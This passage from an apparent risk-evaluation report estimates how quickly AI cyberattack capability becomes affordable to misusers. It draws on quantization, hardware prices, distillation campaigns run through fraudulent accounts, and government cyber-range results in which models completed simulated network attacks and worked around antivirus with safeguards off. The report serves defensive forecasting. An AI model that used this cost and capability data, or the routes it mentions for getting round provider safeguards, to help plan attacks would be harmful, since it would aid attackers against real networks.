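Quantization also speeds up text generation, because the chips have less data to read. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts that data to a quarter, so a model serving a single user could in principle run four times as fast. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because handling the working memory and passing data between chips also take time. When Moonshot AI moved part of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to 4-bit weights, its speed roughly doubled, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Providers with large batches gain less from faster reading, since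 they already use each read for many requests.

### What quantization loses

Quantizing a model to eight bits per weight usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. At four bits, the loss depends much more on the model, the method and the task, and below four bits it becomes hard to avoid. SiliconANGLE notes that heavy compression can particularly harm reasoning models, which work through a problem in several passes.

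The same problem affects long agent tasks. Suppose quantization adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each step. The success rate would fall by only 2% over 20 steps, which would be hard to detect on a short benchmark, but by 63% over 1,000 steps. Agents often correct their mistakes, so the loss may be smaller. Still, a good score on short questions is weak evidence that a compressed model can carry out a long attack.

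Developers can avoid much of the loss through quantization-aware training, in which the model calculates with rounded weights while it is still learning, so it settles on weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot AI did this for K2 Thinking during the later phase of training, and for K3 from supervised fine-tuning (the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers) onwards.

K3's results suggest that this works for long tasks. Moonshot AI compared it with the leading closed models of July 2026:

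| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |

Fable 5's score on SWE-Marathon may be too low, because its provider's safeguards apparently passed the work to another model on 35% of the tasks. There is also no 16-bit K3 to compare with, so these scores can't be used to measure how much performance K3 lost to rounding. But they do show that a model with 4-bit weights can compete on long tasks. A model that someone else compresses after training could lose much more performance.

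Quantization can be worthwhile for a misuser even if it makes the model less accurate. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs $167 on average. If quantization halves the cost of an attempt and the success rate drops to 40%, a success costs $125. If the rate drops to 20%, a success costs $250. Quantization reduces the cost per success only when the success rate falls by a smaller proportion than the cost of an attempt. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to run the harmful task itself, at full length, on the quantized model.

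The saving from quantization also can't be repeated every year. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory fourfold, and another fourfold cut would leave one bit, which allows only two values. Past price declines already include the spread of quantization, so applying a further factor for it to a rate projected from those declines would count it twice. A separate, one-time reduction makes sense only when the evaluator measured the price at high precision and the misuser has weights that nobody has compressed yet.

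### Chip and memory prices in 2026

The past decline in prices also came partly from cheaper hardware, but hardware became more expensive in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the market had expected the H100 to get cheaper as newer chips arrived, but demand from AI agents and open-weight models grew faster than supply.

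Memory prices rose even more. In the first quarter of 2026, the contract price of one common type was on course to reach about four times its level a year earlier, and that of another about five times. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned buying new machines.

For a time, having enough money didn't guarantee access to the chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, the number Moonshot AI recommends for K3, half of the providers it asked had sold out. A small customer with no track record and something to hide would probably have had more trouble than SemiAnalysis, which arranges such deals regularly.

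The shortage may now be easing. In mid-November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that by the end of the month, SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic had returned some chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also cites brokers who said that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. These are a few early reports, and rents could rise again.

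To see how much dearer hardware slows the decline, an evaluator can take the hardware share out of the projected rate and put in the actual change. Of the central 5-fold annual fall, about 1.4-fold comes from hardware, on the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues. If everything else improves at the usual pace:

| Cost of computing over the year | Fall in price of a fixed capability | What $10,000 becomes |
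|---|---|---|
| Falls 1.4-fold, as before | 5-fold | $2,000 |
| Stays the same | 3.6-fold | $2,800 |
| Rises 38% | 2.6-fold | $3,900 |

One year of the worst case would delay reaching every later price by about five months. That probably overstates the effect, because it uses the rent of an ageing chip. The B200, a Blackwell chip, reads memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so it can generate text more cheaply even at twice the rent.

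Tokens seem to have kept getting cheaper anyway. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Since rents rose, this implies that better models and software more than offset the increase. The hardware shortage is a reason to give the slow, 3-fold case more weight for a year or so, especially for misusers who run their own machines, but not to expect prices to stop falling.

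### When a capability reaches a home computer

The hardware costs very little once a model with the dangerous capability can run on a gaming graphics card. Using models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time, though rising memory prices may have changed that.

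In Epoch AI's data, the lag varies with the test. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53. But o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, and no small model in the data had reached that by August 2025, although one had scored 74%.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That estimate may be too short for the ability to carry out a long cyberattack. Of the four measures behind it, two are sets of exam-style questions and one ranks chatbots by users' votes, and Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. An agent that works for many hours also needs memory for its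 notes as well as its weights, and a 32-gigabyte card has little to spare.

More recently, Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already behind the best closed models. It scored 46% on DeepSWE, a software test in Moonshot AI's comparison, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%. Osman's forecast therefore implies that small machines lag the frontier by more than 18 months, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months. For long agent tasks, one to two years seems more reasonable than Epoch AI's range.

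Once a capable enough model fits on such a card, the main limit on using it is time. At 35 tokens per second, generating ten million tokens takes a little over three days. If the card draws 450 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $5. No provider sees the requests, and the owner can leave the machine running until the job is done.

Some harmful uses had reached this point by January 2026. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND paper, looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Using benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The highest score on the list was only 52%, so the finding is about small models catching up with moderately good models, not the frontier.

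Puri then estimated how much computing a misuser would need for disinformation, personalised phishing emails, cloned voices and faked images. Puri took a real campaign of each type, broke it into pieces of text, audio and images, and measured the computation for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. Because details such as the length of a post were uncertain, Puri ran many simulations with different values. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. The capacity of ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded even the upper estimates.

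These results assume that small models are good enough, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In one experiment that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The results show that running costs no longer prevent anyone from carrying out cheap, high-volume deception, but they don't show that a small model could take over a company network, because none of the campaigns needs an agent to reason for hours.

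Puri considers the objection that limits on computing would at least keep such campaigns small. Such limits would help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, but a small campaign can still matter. The automated posts around the Brexit referendum numbered only about 50,000 to 100,000. At a hypothetical 100 tokens each, 100,000 posts would take ten million tokens, which the gaming card could generate in three days.

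Governments also couldn't limit computing tightly enough to block these campaigns without blocking a great deal of ordinary work. Puri measured several legitimate uses of AI, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

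## Allowing for distillation and open-weight models

To run a dangerous capability privately, a misuser needs the weights of a model that has it. Most people have to wait until a developer releases an open-weight model that matches the closed model where the capability first appeared. In cybersecurity, where dangerous capabilities are best measured, that wait has recently been about four to seven months. Developers of open-weight models can shorten it by training on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation, but how much this helps is disputed.

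### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A simple version has four steps:

1. Write a large set of prompts that call for the skill, such as programming tasks.
2. Have the teacher answer them, with its reasoning written out if possible.
3. Discard answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's answers, one token at a time.

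In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its average loss:

**loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)**

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave that token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gave it 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer distilling its own model can get more from each example than an outsider, who usually sees only the text. The developer can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as good.

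Distillation avoids much of the trial and error that went into training the teacher model. If the student model is also smaller, it costs less to run. Epoch AI gives distillation as a leading example of why running costs fall, so the projected price declines already include it, as they do quantization. An evaluator who applied a further discount for distillation would count it twice.

Distillation also affects who controls the capability. When a developer distils its own model and sells the smaller version, the price falls but the developer's safeguards still apply. If a rival distils the model without permission, the rival controls the result and can publish the weights. Once the weights of a capable model are public, no provider can stop people from distilling it into a smaller one.

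### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said the developers reached it through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

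The last column below is a rough estimate of what the outputs would cost at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens:

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills allegedly targeted | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | $12,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | $270,000 |
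| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | $1 million |

Long agent sessions could cost many times more, but a well-funded startup could afford them. None of the listed skills is specific to hacking, although a long cyberattack depends on several of them.

In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article by Chen and Zhang (2026) in China's Global Times. Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3.

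In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, so the companies may have paid less than the table suggests.

The replies have come mostly from individuals. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that distillation is a common technique for compressing models and that the allegations reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence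 and some highlighted K3's own technical innovations.

Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Moonshot would therefore have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which Xia suggested was implausibly fast.

Given those dates, K3 can't be mainly a copy of Fable. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs late in training, and the dates have no bearing on the alleged campaign against earlier Claude models. Developers can also change targets quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

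How much the copying helped is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Nobody has published how much worse the student models would have been without the sixteen million exchanges. Blocking distillation would lengthen the open-weight lag considerably if the agencies are right, but would do little if Moonshot's defenders are. Evaluators therefore shouldn't yet assume a longer lag because Anthropic has improved its detection.

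### What a student may fail to learn

Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall. One likely reason is that a student model learns from the teacher's work, which contains few of the mistakes the student will make. This hardly matters on a short question, but several hours into an attack, the student may be in a situation the teacher never got into, with no example of how to recover. Developers can reduce the problem by letting the student practise and training it on its own successes, but this takes more computation and tasks with checkable results.

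Distillation also probably can't give strong general abilities as an agent to models below a certain size, though nobody has established what that size is. This limit matters most for people with home computers, since a 32-gigabyte graphics card holds at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, and that leaves no room for working memory. If a long cyberattack needs a larger model, the capability could become cheap to buy from a provider without ever running well on such a card.

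Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that the larger open-weight models have similar weaknesses. In *Import AI 465*, he describes some brittleness in Kimi K3 that suggests tuning towards benchmarks, and he thinks open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores imply. Anthropic competes with the developers of these models, but AISI's tests give his view some support.

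### The lag in AISI's July study

AISI published its first public estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which were the candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. For each, it looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

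The first set of tests consisted of 70 narrow cyber tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 |
| Apprentice (1–3 years' experience) | 25 |
| Practitioner (3–10 years) | 19 |
| Expert (over 10 years) | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A limit of 2.5 million tokens can understate a model's ability, but GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

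GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but the comparison is weakest at the expert level, which matters most for serious attacks, because that level had only eight tasks.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges. Over ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack route, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier.

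AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the technical skill for the next step or had lost track of a long operation. Brittleness would also produce good results on short tasks and worse ones on long attacks.

AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. There is moderate evidence that the lag has shortened, since the two ranges overlap and the new one comes from only two models. AISI also warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

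### Cheap runs and cheap successes

The same study compared costs at the prices each developer advertised:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
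| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus per token but 45 times cheaper per solved task. If both models used a similar mix of token types, V4-Pro needed about 60% more tokens to do the same work. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus per token and 2.5 times cheaper per task, so it apparently needed about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus.

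A 45-fold fall in five months is much faster than the 30-fold annual decline in the fast case. But it is a poor guide to how quickly a new capability gets cheaper, because AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved every time. Cheaper models might have been able to solve those tasks well before V4-Pro came out.

The open-weight prices are also uncertain. AISI ran those models through other providers and notes that real computing costs may differ from the advertised prices. Someone renting chips to run a model alone would pay more. At 20 times the provider's price, as in the earlier example, a 100-million-token run would cost $24 with V4-Pro and $920 with GLM-5.2. V4-Pro would still be cheaper than Opus, but GLM-5.2 would cost over ten times as much as Opus.

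Every run at these prices failed to solve The Last Ones, so neither open-weight model had a measurable cost per success. The $1.19 runs all stalled in the first half of the attack, so their low price does not mean that a successful attack would be cheap.

### Kimi K3's single success

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones. AISI tested it in July with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also evaluates models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results, with exact benchmark scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

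| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full solves | None | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for partial progress. The highest level, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. A model that fails on all 41 could still have a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks.

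An average of 17 steps out of 32 was probably less than half the work of an attack. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

How far K3 lagged behind closed models depends on the measure. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first closed model to complete the network, and K3 did so three months later. In average progress, K3 was five months behind, because Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged about 16 steps. K3 had not yet matched the reliability of the best closed models, which completed the network in six or seven attempts out of ten.

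Even the first closed model to succeed, the original version of Mythos Preview, had a higher measured success rate, at 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, equally capable models could easily differ by one success versus three, but a difference of one versus seven is much less likely to be luck.

Reliability affects the price directly. In a hypothetical comparison, an attempt with an open-weight model costs $50 and an attempt with a closed model costs $85:

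| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
| Average cost per success | $500 | $121 |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success | 29 | 3 |
| Cost of those attempts | $1,450 | $255 |

The model with cheaper attempts costs four times as much per success. It costs nearly six times as much for an attacker who has a single target and wants to be 95% sure of success.

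K3's cost per success is very uncertain. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its success rate, so a success could cost from about two to 400 times as much as an attempt. An evaluator could narrow this range a great deal with another 40 attempts.

### A hypothesis about K3's weak exploits

K3 performed close to the leading closed models on ordinary programming tests but far below them on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that filtered training data may explain the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's outputs, it would have collected many examples of programming and agent work but few of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's safety classifiers block those requests. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards when they tested the US models, so the tests revealed skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

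Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and it assumes large-scale distillation, which is disputed. A simpler explanation is that writing a full browser exploit may just be very hard, and K3 may just have been behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 also failed on every exploit, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, because the US agencies also accuse its developer of distillation.

K3 also had more hacking skill than the ExploitBench result suggests. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that the model solved several short tasks involving browser exploitation and memory corruption, two of the skills ExploitBench requires. It was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques, which it could have learned from ordinary text. On FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real systems, it made progress but solved nothing. The hypothesis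 can't be right about hacking in general, though it could still be right about original exploits.

A better test would be to run ExploitBench on an older closed model of about K3's general ability, with its safeguards off. If that model achieved arbitrary code execution on several tasks, missing training data would become a more plausible explanation for K3's failure. If it also scored zero, that explanation would be unnecessary.

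If the hypothesis is correct, safeguards on closed models delay misuse by blocking direct requests and by keeping dangerous examples out of rivals' training data. The second effect may not last long. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer that wanted the missing skill could train a model to learn it by trial and error.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn results

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of K3, in late October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computation in the later stages of training, including practice on hundreds of kinds of task. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also passed GPT-6 Astra and recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and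 Meta on Artificial Analysis's general index.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A low exploit score for this version would therefore be weak evidence about filtered training data.

Despite this reduction, K3.1 Pro could carry out long attacks. In December, AISI announced that *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out in June, and AISI treats it as the closed frontier of that month. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

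| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (starts inside a hardened small network) | 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced (starts outside, without credentials) | 1 of 10 | None, best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy (no planted attack route) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The Doing Life network has real-time antivirus software on every machine and cryptographically signed traffic. Both models sometimes worked around the antivirus. As in AISI's other tests, no defenders were responding. With 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the models.

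K3.1 Pro followed Mythos 5 by about four and a half months, within AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more capable. By the autumn, open-weight developers had repeated the spring's large jump in capability, which AISI hadn't been sure they could do.

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42 at Moonshot's prices, not counting failed runs. If each failed run cost at least as much, and the $42 figure applies to both Doing Life ranges, a success cost at least $140 on the first and $420 on the second. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder Zero Energy for a median of $168, so an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards would have got a harder attack for about the same money. The open-weight K3.1 Pro had the advantage of needing no such workaround, since it refused none of AISI's tasks even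 though AISI hadn't modified it.

### Choosing a lag for the estimate

General benchmarks are a poor way to choose the lag. K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index within about two months of Astra's release. Yet K3.1 Pro never solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had solved in every completed run. An evaluator relying on the index would have concluded that the lag had nearly disappeared, while AISI was measuring a large gap in the most dangerous skill it tests.

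For a long cyberattack, a reasonable central estimate is that an open-weight model takes 4 to 7 months to perform about as well as a closed one. A sensible slow case is 10 months, the top of AISI's 2025 range. If the closed model succeeds in every run, an open-weight model may first succeed months before it becomes reliable. The evaluator should therefore state the success rate that counts as a match and look for the first open-weight model to reach it.

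The count should end when the weights become available, because until then the developer can still monitor customers or close their accounts. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service about eleven days before the date it had promised for the weights, and it planned a similar gap for K3. Eleven days is a small part of a six-month lag, but a developer could choose to wait longer.

The cyber figures don't apply to other fields, and AISI warns against using them that way. On OpenAI's 2025 test of laboratory knowledge about pathogens, gpt-oss-120b nearly equalled the company's best closed model, so there was hardly any lag. For biological advice, an evaluator should start by assuming that open-weight models already offer most of what closed ones do, then look for specific tasks where they don't.

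## Calculating the delay

How long cost keeps a given actor out depends on three quantities. C is the cost per success when the capability first appears, B is the most the actor would pay for a success, and r is the number of times the price falls in a year. After t years, a success costs:

**cost after t years = C ÷ r^t**

The barrier ends when this cost has fallen to B, which happens when r^t equals C ÷ B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

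**delay in years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)**

If C is already below B, the formula gives a negative number, and the delay is zero.

Counting how many times the cost has to halve gives the same answer. If a success costs 40 times what the actor can pay, the cost has to halve 5.3 times. If costs fall 5-fold a year, each halving takes 5.2 months, so the delay is about 27 months.

Only the cost of running the model falls at the rate r, so the evaluator should first subtract the actor's other expenses from B. An actor who has $500 but needs $600 for other expenses can't proceed, however cheap the model gets. An actor who needs one particular success may also have to budget for three times the average cost, which adds about eight months to the delay if running costs fall 5-fold a year.

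### A worked case

Suppose a harmful task takes 10 billion tokens per success, including failed attempts, at an average of $2 per million tokens. C is then $20,000. Agents can now use tokens on this scale. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the newsletter Latent.Space (2026) reports that its staff used more than 20 billion tokens while testing the model, and that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

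If the actor has $500 and no other expenses, C ÷ B is 40:

| Fall in price per year | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years |
| 30-fold | 1.1 years |
| 40-fold | 1.0 year |

The price record supports projections of up to two years. The first two answers are longer than that, so an evaluator should report them as "probably more than two years". The formula also assumes that prices fall smoothly, but real prices drop in steps as new models come out. If cheaper models arrived every six months and each cut the price by the same proportion, the actor in the 5-fold case would gain access with the fifth release, after 2.5 years.

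### Adding an open-weight model

An open-weight model may offer the same capability at a lower price than projected. If one matches the closed model after six months, within AISI's range of four to seven, its effect on the delay depends on its cost per success. In AISI's July comparison, one open-weight model solved tasks at 1/45 of the closed model's cost, and another at 2/5.

If the open-weight model cuts the cost of a success to a forty-fifth of its launch level, a success costs $444, which the actor can afford, so the delay ends at six months whatever the value of r. If it cuts the cost only to two-fifths, a success costs $8,000. When prices generally fall 10-fold a year, a success already costs about $6,300 at six months, so the open-weight model doesn't shorten the delay.

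The open-weight model shortens the delay only if it costs less than the projected price on the day it comes out. Six months after launch, that price is 58% of the launch cost if prices fall 3-fold a year, 45% at 5-fold, 32% at 10-fold and 18% at 30-fold. At 3-fold, the $8,000 model would therefore bring the actor's date forward, but only by about four months.

These figures are for an actor who buys tokens from a company that hosts the model. In the earlier example, someone who rented chips for a single job paid about 20 times the provider's price. At that ratio, the cost would rise from $444 to nearly $8,900, and the actor would still have to wait.

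For an actor who can't get past the closed model's safeguards, the delay is the time until the open-weight model appears plus the time its price then takes to fall to B. With the $8,000 model and a 10-fold rate, that is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 years, slightly longer than the 1.6 years for someone who can use either model.

### How errors change the answer

If C is ten times too high or B ten times too low, the calculated delay is too long by ln(10) ÷ ln(r). That is 2.1 years at 3-fold a year, 1.4 at 5-fold, 1.0 at 10-fold and 0.7 at 30-fold. With B still at $500, the results are:

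| Cost per success at launch | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.3 years | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $20,000 | 3.4 years | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| $200,000 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The agent software alone can cause a tenfold error in C. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and costs on a set of unfamiliar games in two setups, which EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) identifies as a standard harness and a "Provider Adapter". At low effort, the model scored 17.5% for $38,166 in the standard harness and 98.0% for $21,298 with the adapter. Cost divided by score, a rough stand-in for cost per success, differed between the setups by a factor of 10 at low effort and 2.4 at maximum effort. An evaluator who had tested only the standard harness at low effort would have overestimated the delay by more than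 a year at the central rate.

B is just as easy to get wrong. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly attributes the fall in attackers' costs to "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models. If a reseller charged a tenth of the list price, a $500 budget would buy as much as $5,000 does at list price. In the worked case, with costs falling 5-fold a year, that would cut the delay from 2.3 years to 0.9.

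An error in r matters more when the gap between cost and budget is large. If a success costs twice the budget, the delay is about eight months at 3-fold a year and about two months at 30-fold. If it costs 400 times the budget, the delays at those two rates differ by nearly four years. When the gap is small, an evaluator should therefore put any extra effort into more test runs and a better estimate of the actor's budget, since more research on price trends would hardly change the result.

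### Testing the method on Zero Energy

AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, allow a small check of the formula. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, solved it at a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days later and solved it for $168. In September, the formula would have predicted that someone with $200 could afford the attack in 8.3 months if costs fell 3-fold a year, 5.7 months at 5-fold and 2.7 months at 30-fold. The actual wait was 2.5 months, slightly shorter than the 30-fold estimate.

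However, the result depends on the budget. For someone with $150, the fast case predicts a wait of 3.7 months, until late December, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was still above $150. One price drop can therefore make the same rate look too slow for a buyer with one budget and about right for a buyer with another.

The fall from $429 to $168 is 2.55-fold. If it continued at that pace for a year, the annual fall would be:

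**2.55^(365 ÷ 75) ≈ 96-fold**

Two points are too few to establish that rate. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so the error can't be estimated from the fit. Converting 75 days to a year also raises the ratio to nearly the fifth power, which magnifies any error in it. A true ratio of 1.5 would give an annual rate of 7-fold, while a ratio of 4 would give about 850-fold. Each cost is a median of only 11 or 12 runs, and the runs varied a lot in cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest at $50.

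The dates are also partly arbitrary. According to Constantin, AISI ran its tests on 10–13 November with a version that OpenAI had not yet released, so the cheaper model existed at least a week before its launch. Counting to 10 November gives a rate of 153-fold a year. If OpenAI had released the model a month later than it did, the rate would have been 26-fold a year.

Measuring from one release to the next also tends to overstate how fast prices fall, because it includes the drop in price but not the flat period that usually follows. If no cheaper model solved Zero Energy for another six months, the same drop would average less than 4-fold a year.

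An even more extreme example comes from the same autumn. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the cost kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall more than a billionfold.

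Even if the 96-fold rate were right, it would shorten the delay in the worked case only slightly, from 1.1 years at the 30-fold rate to 0.8 years.

### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens

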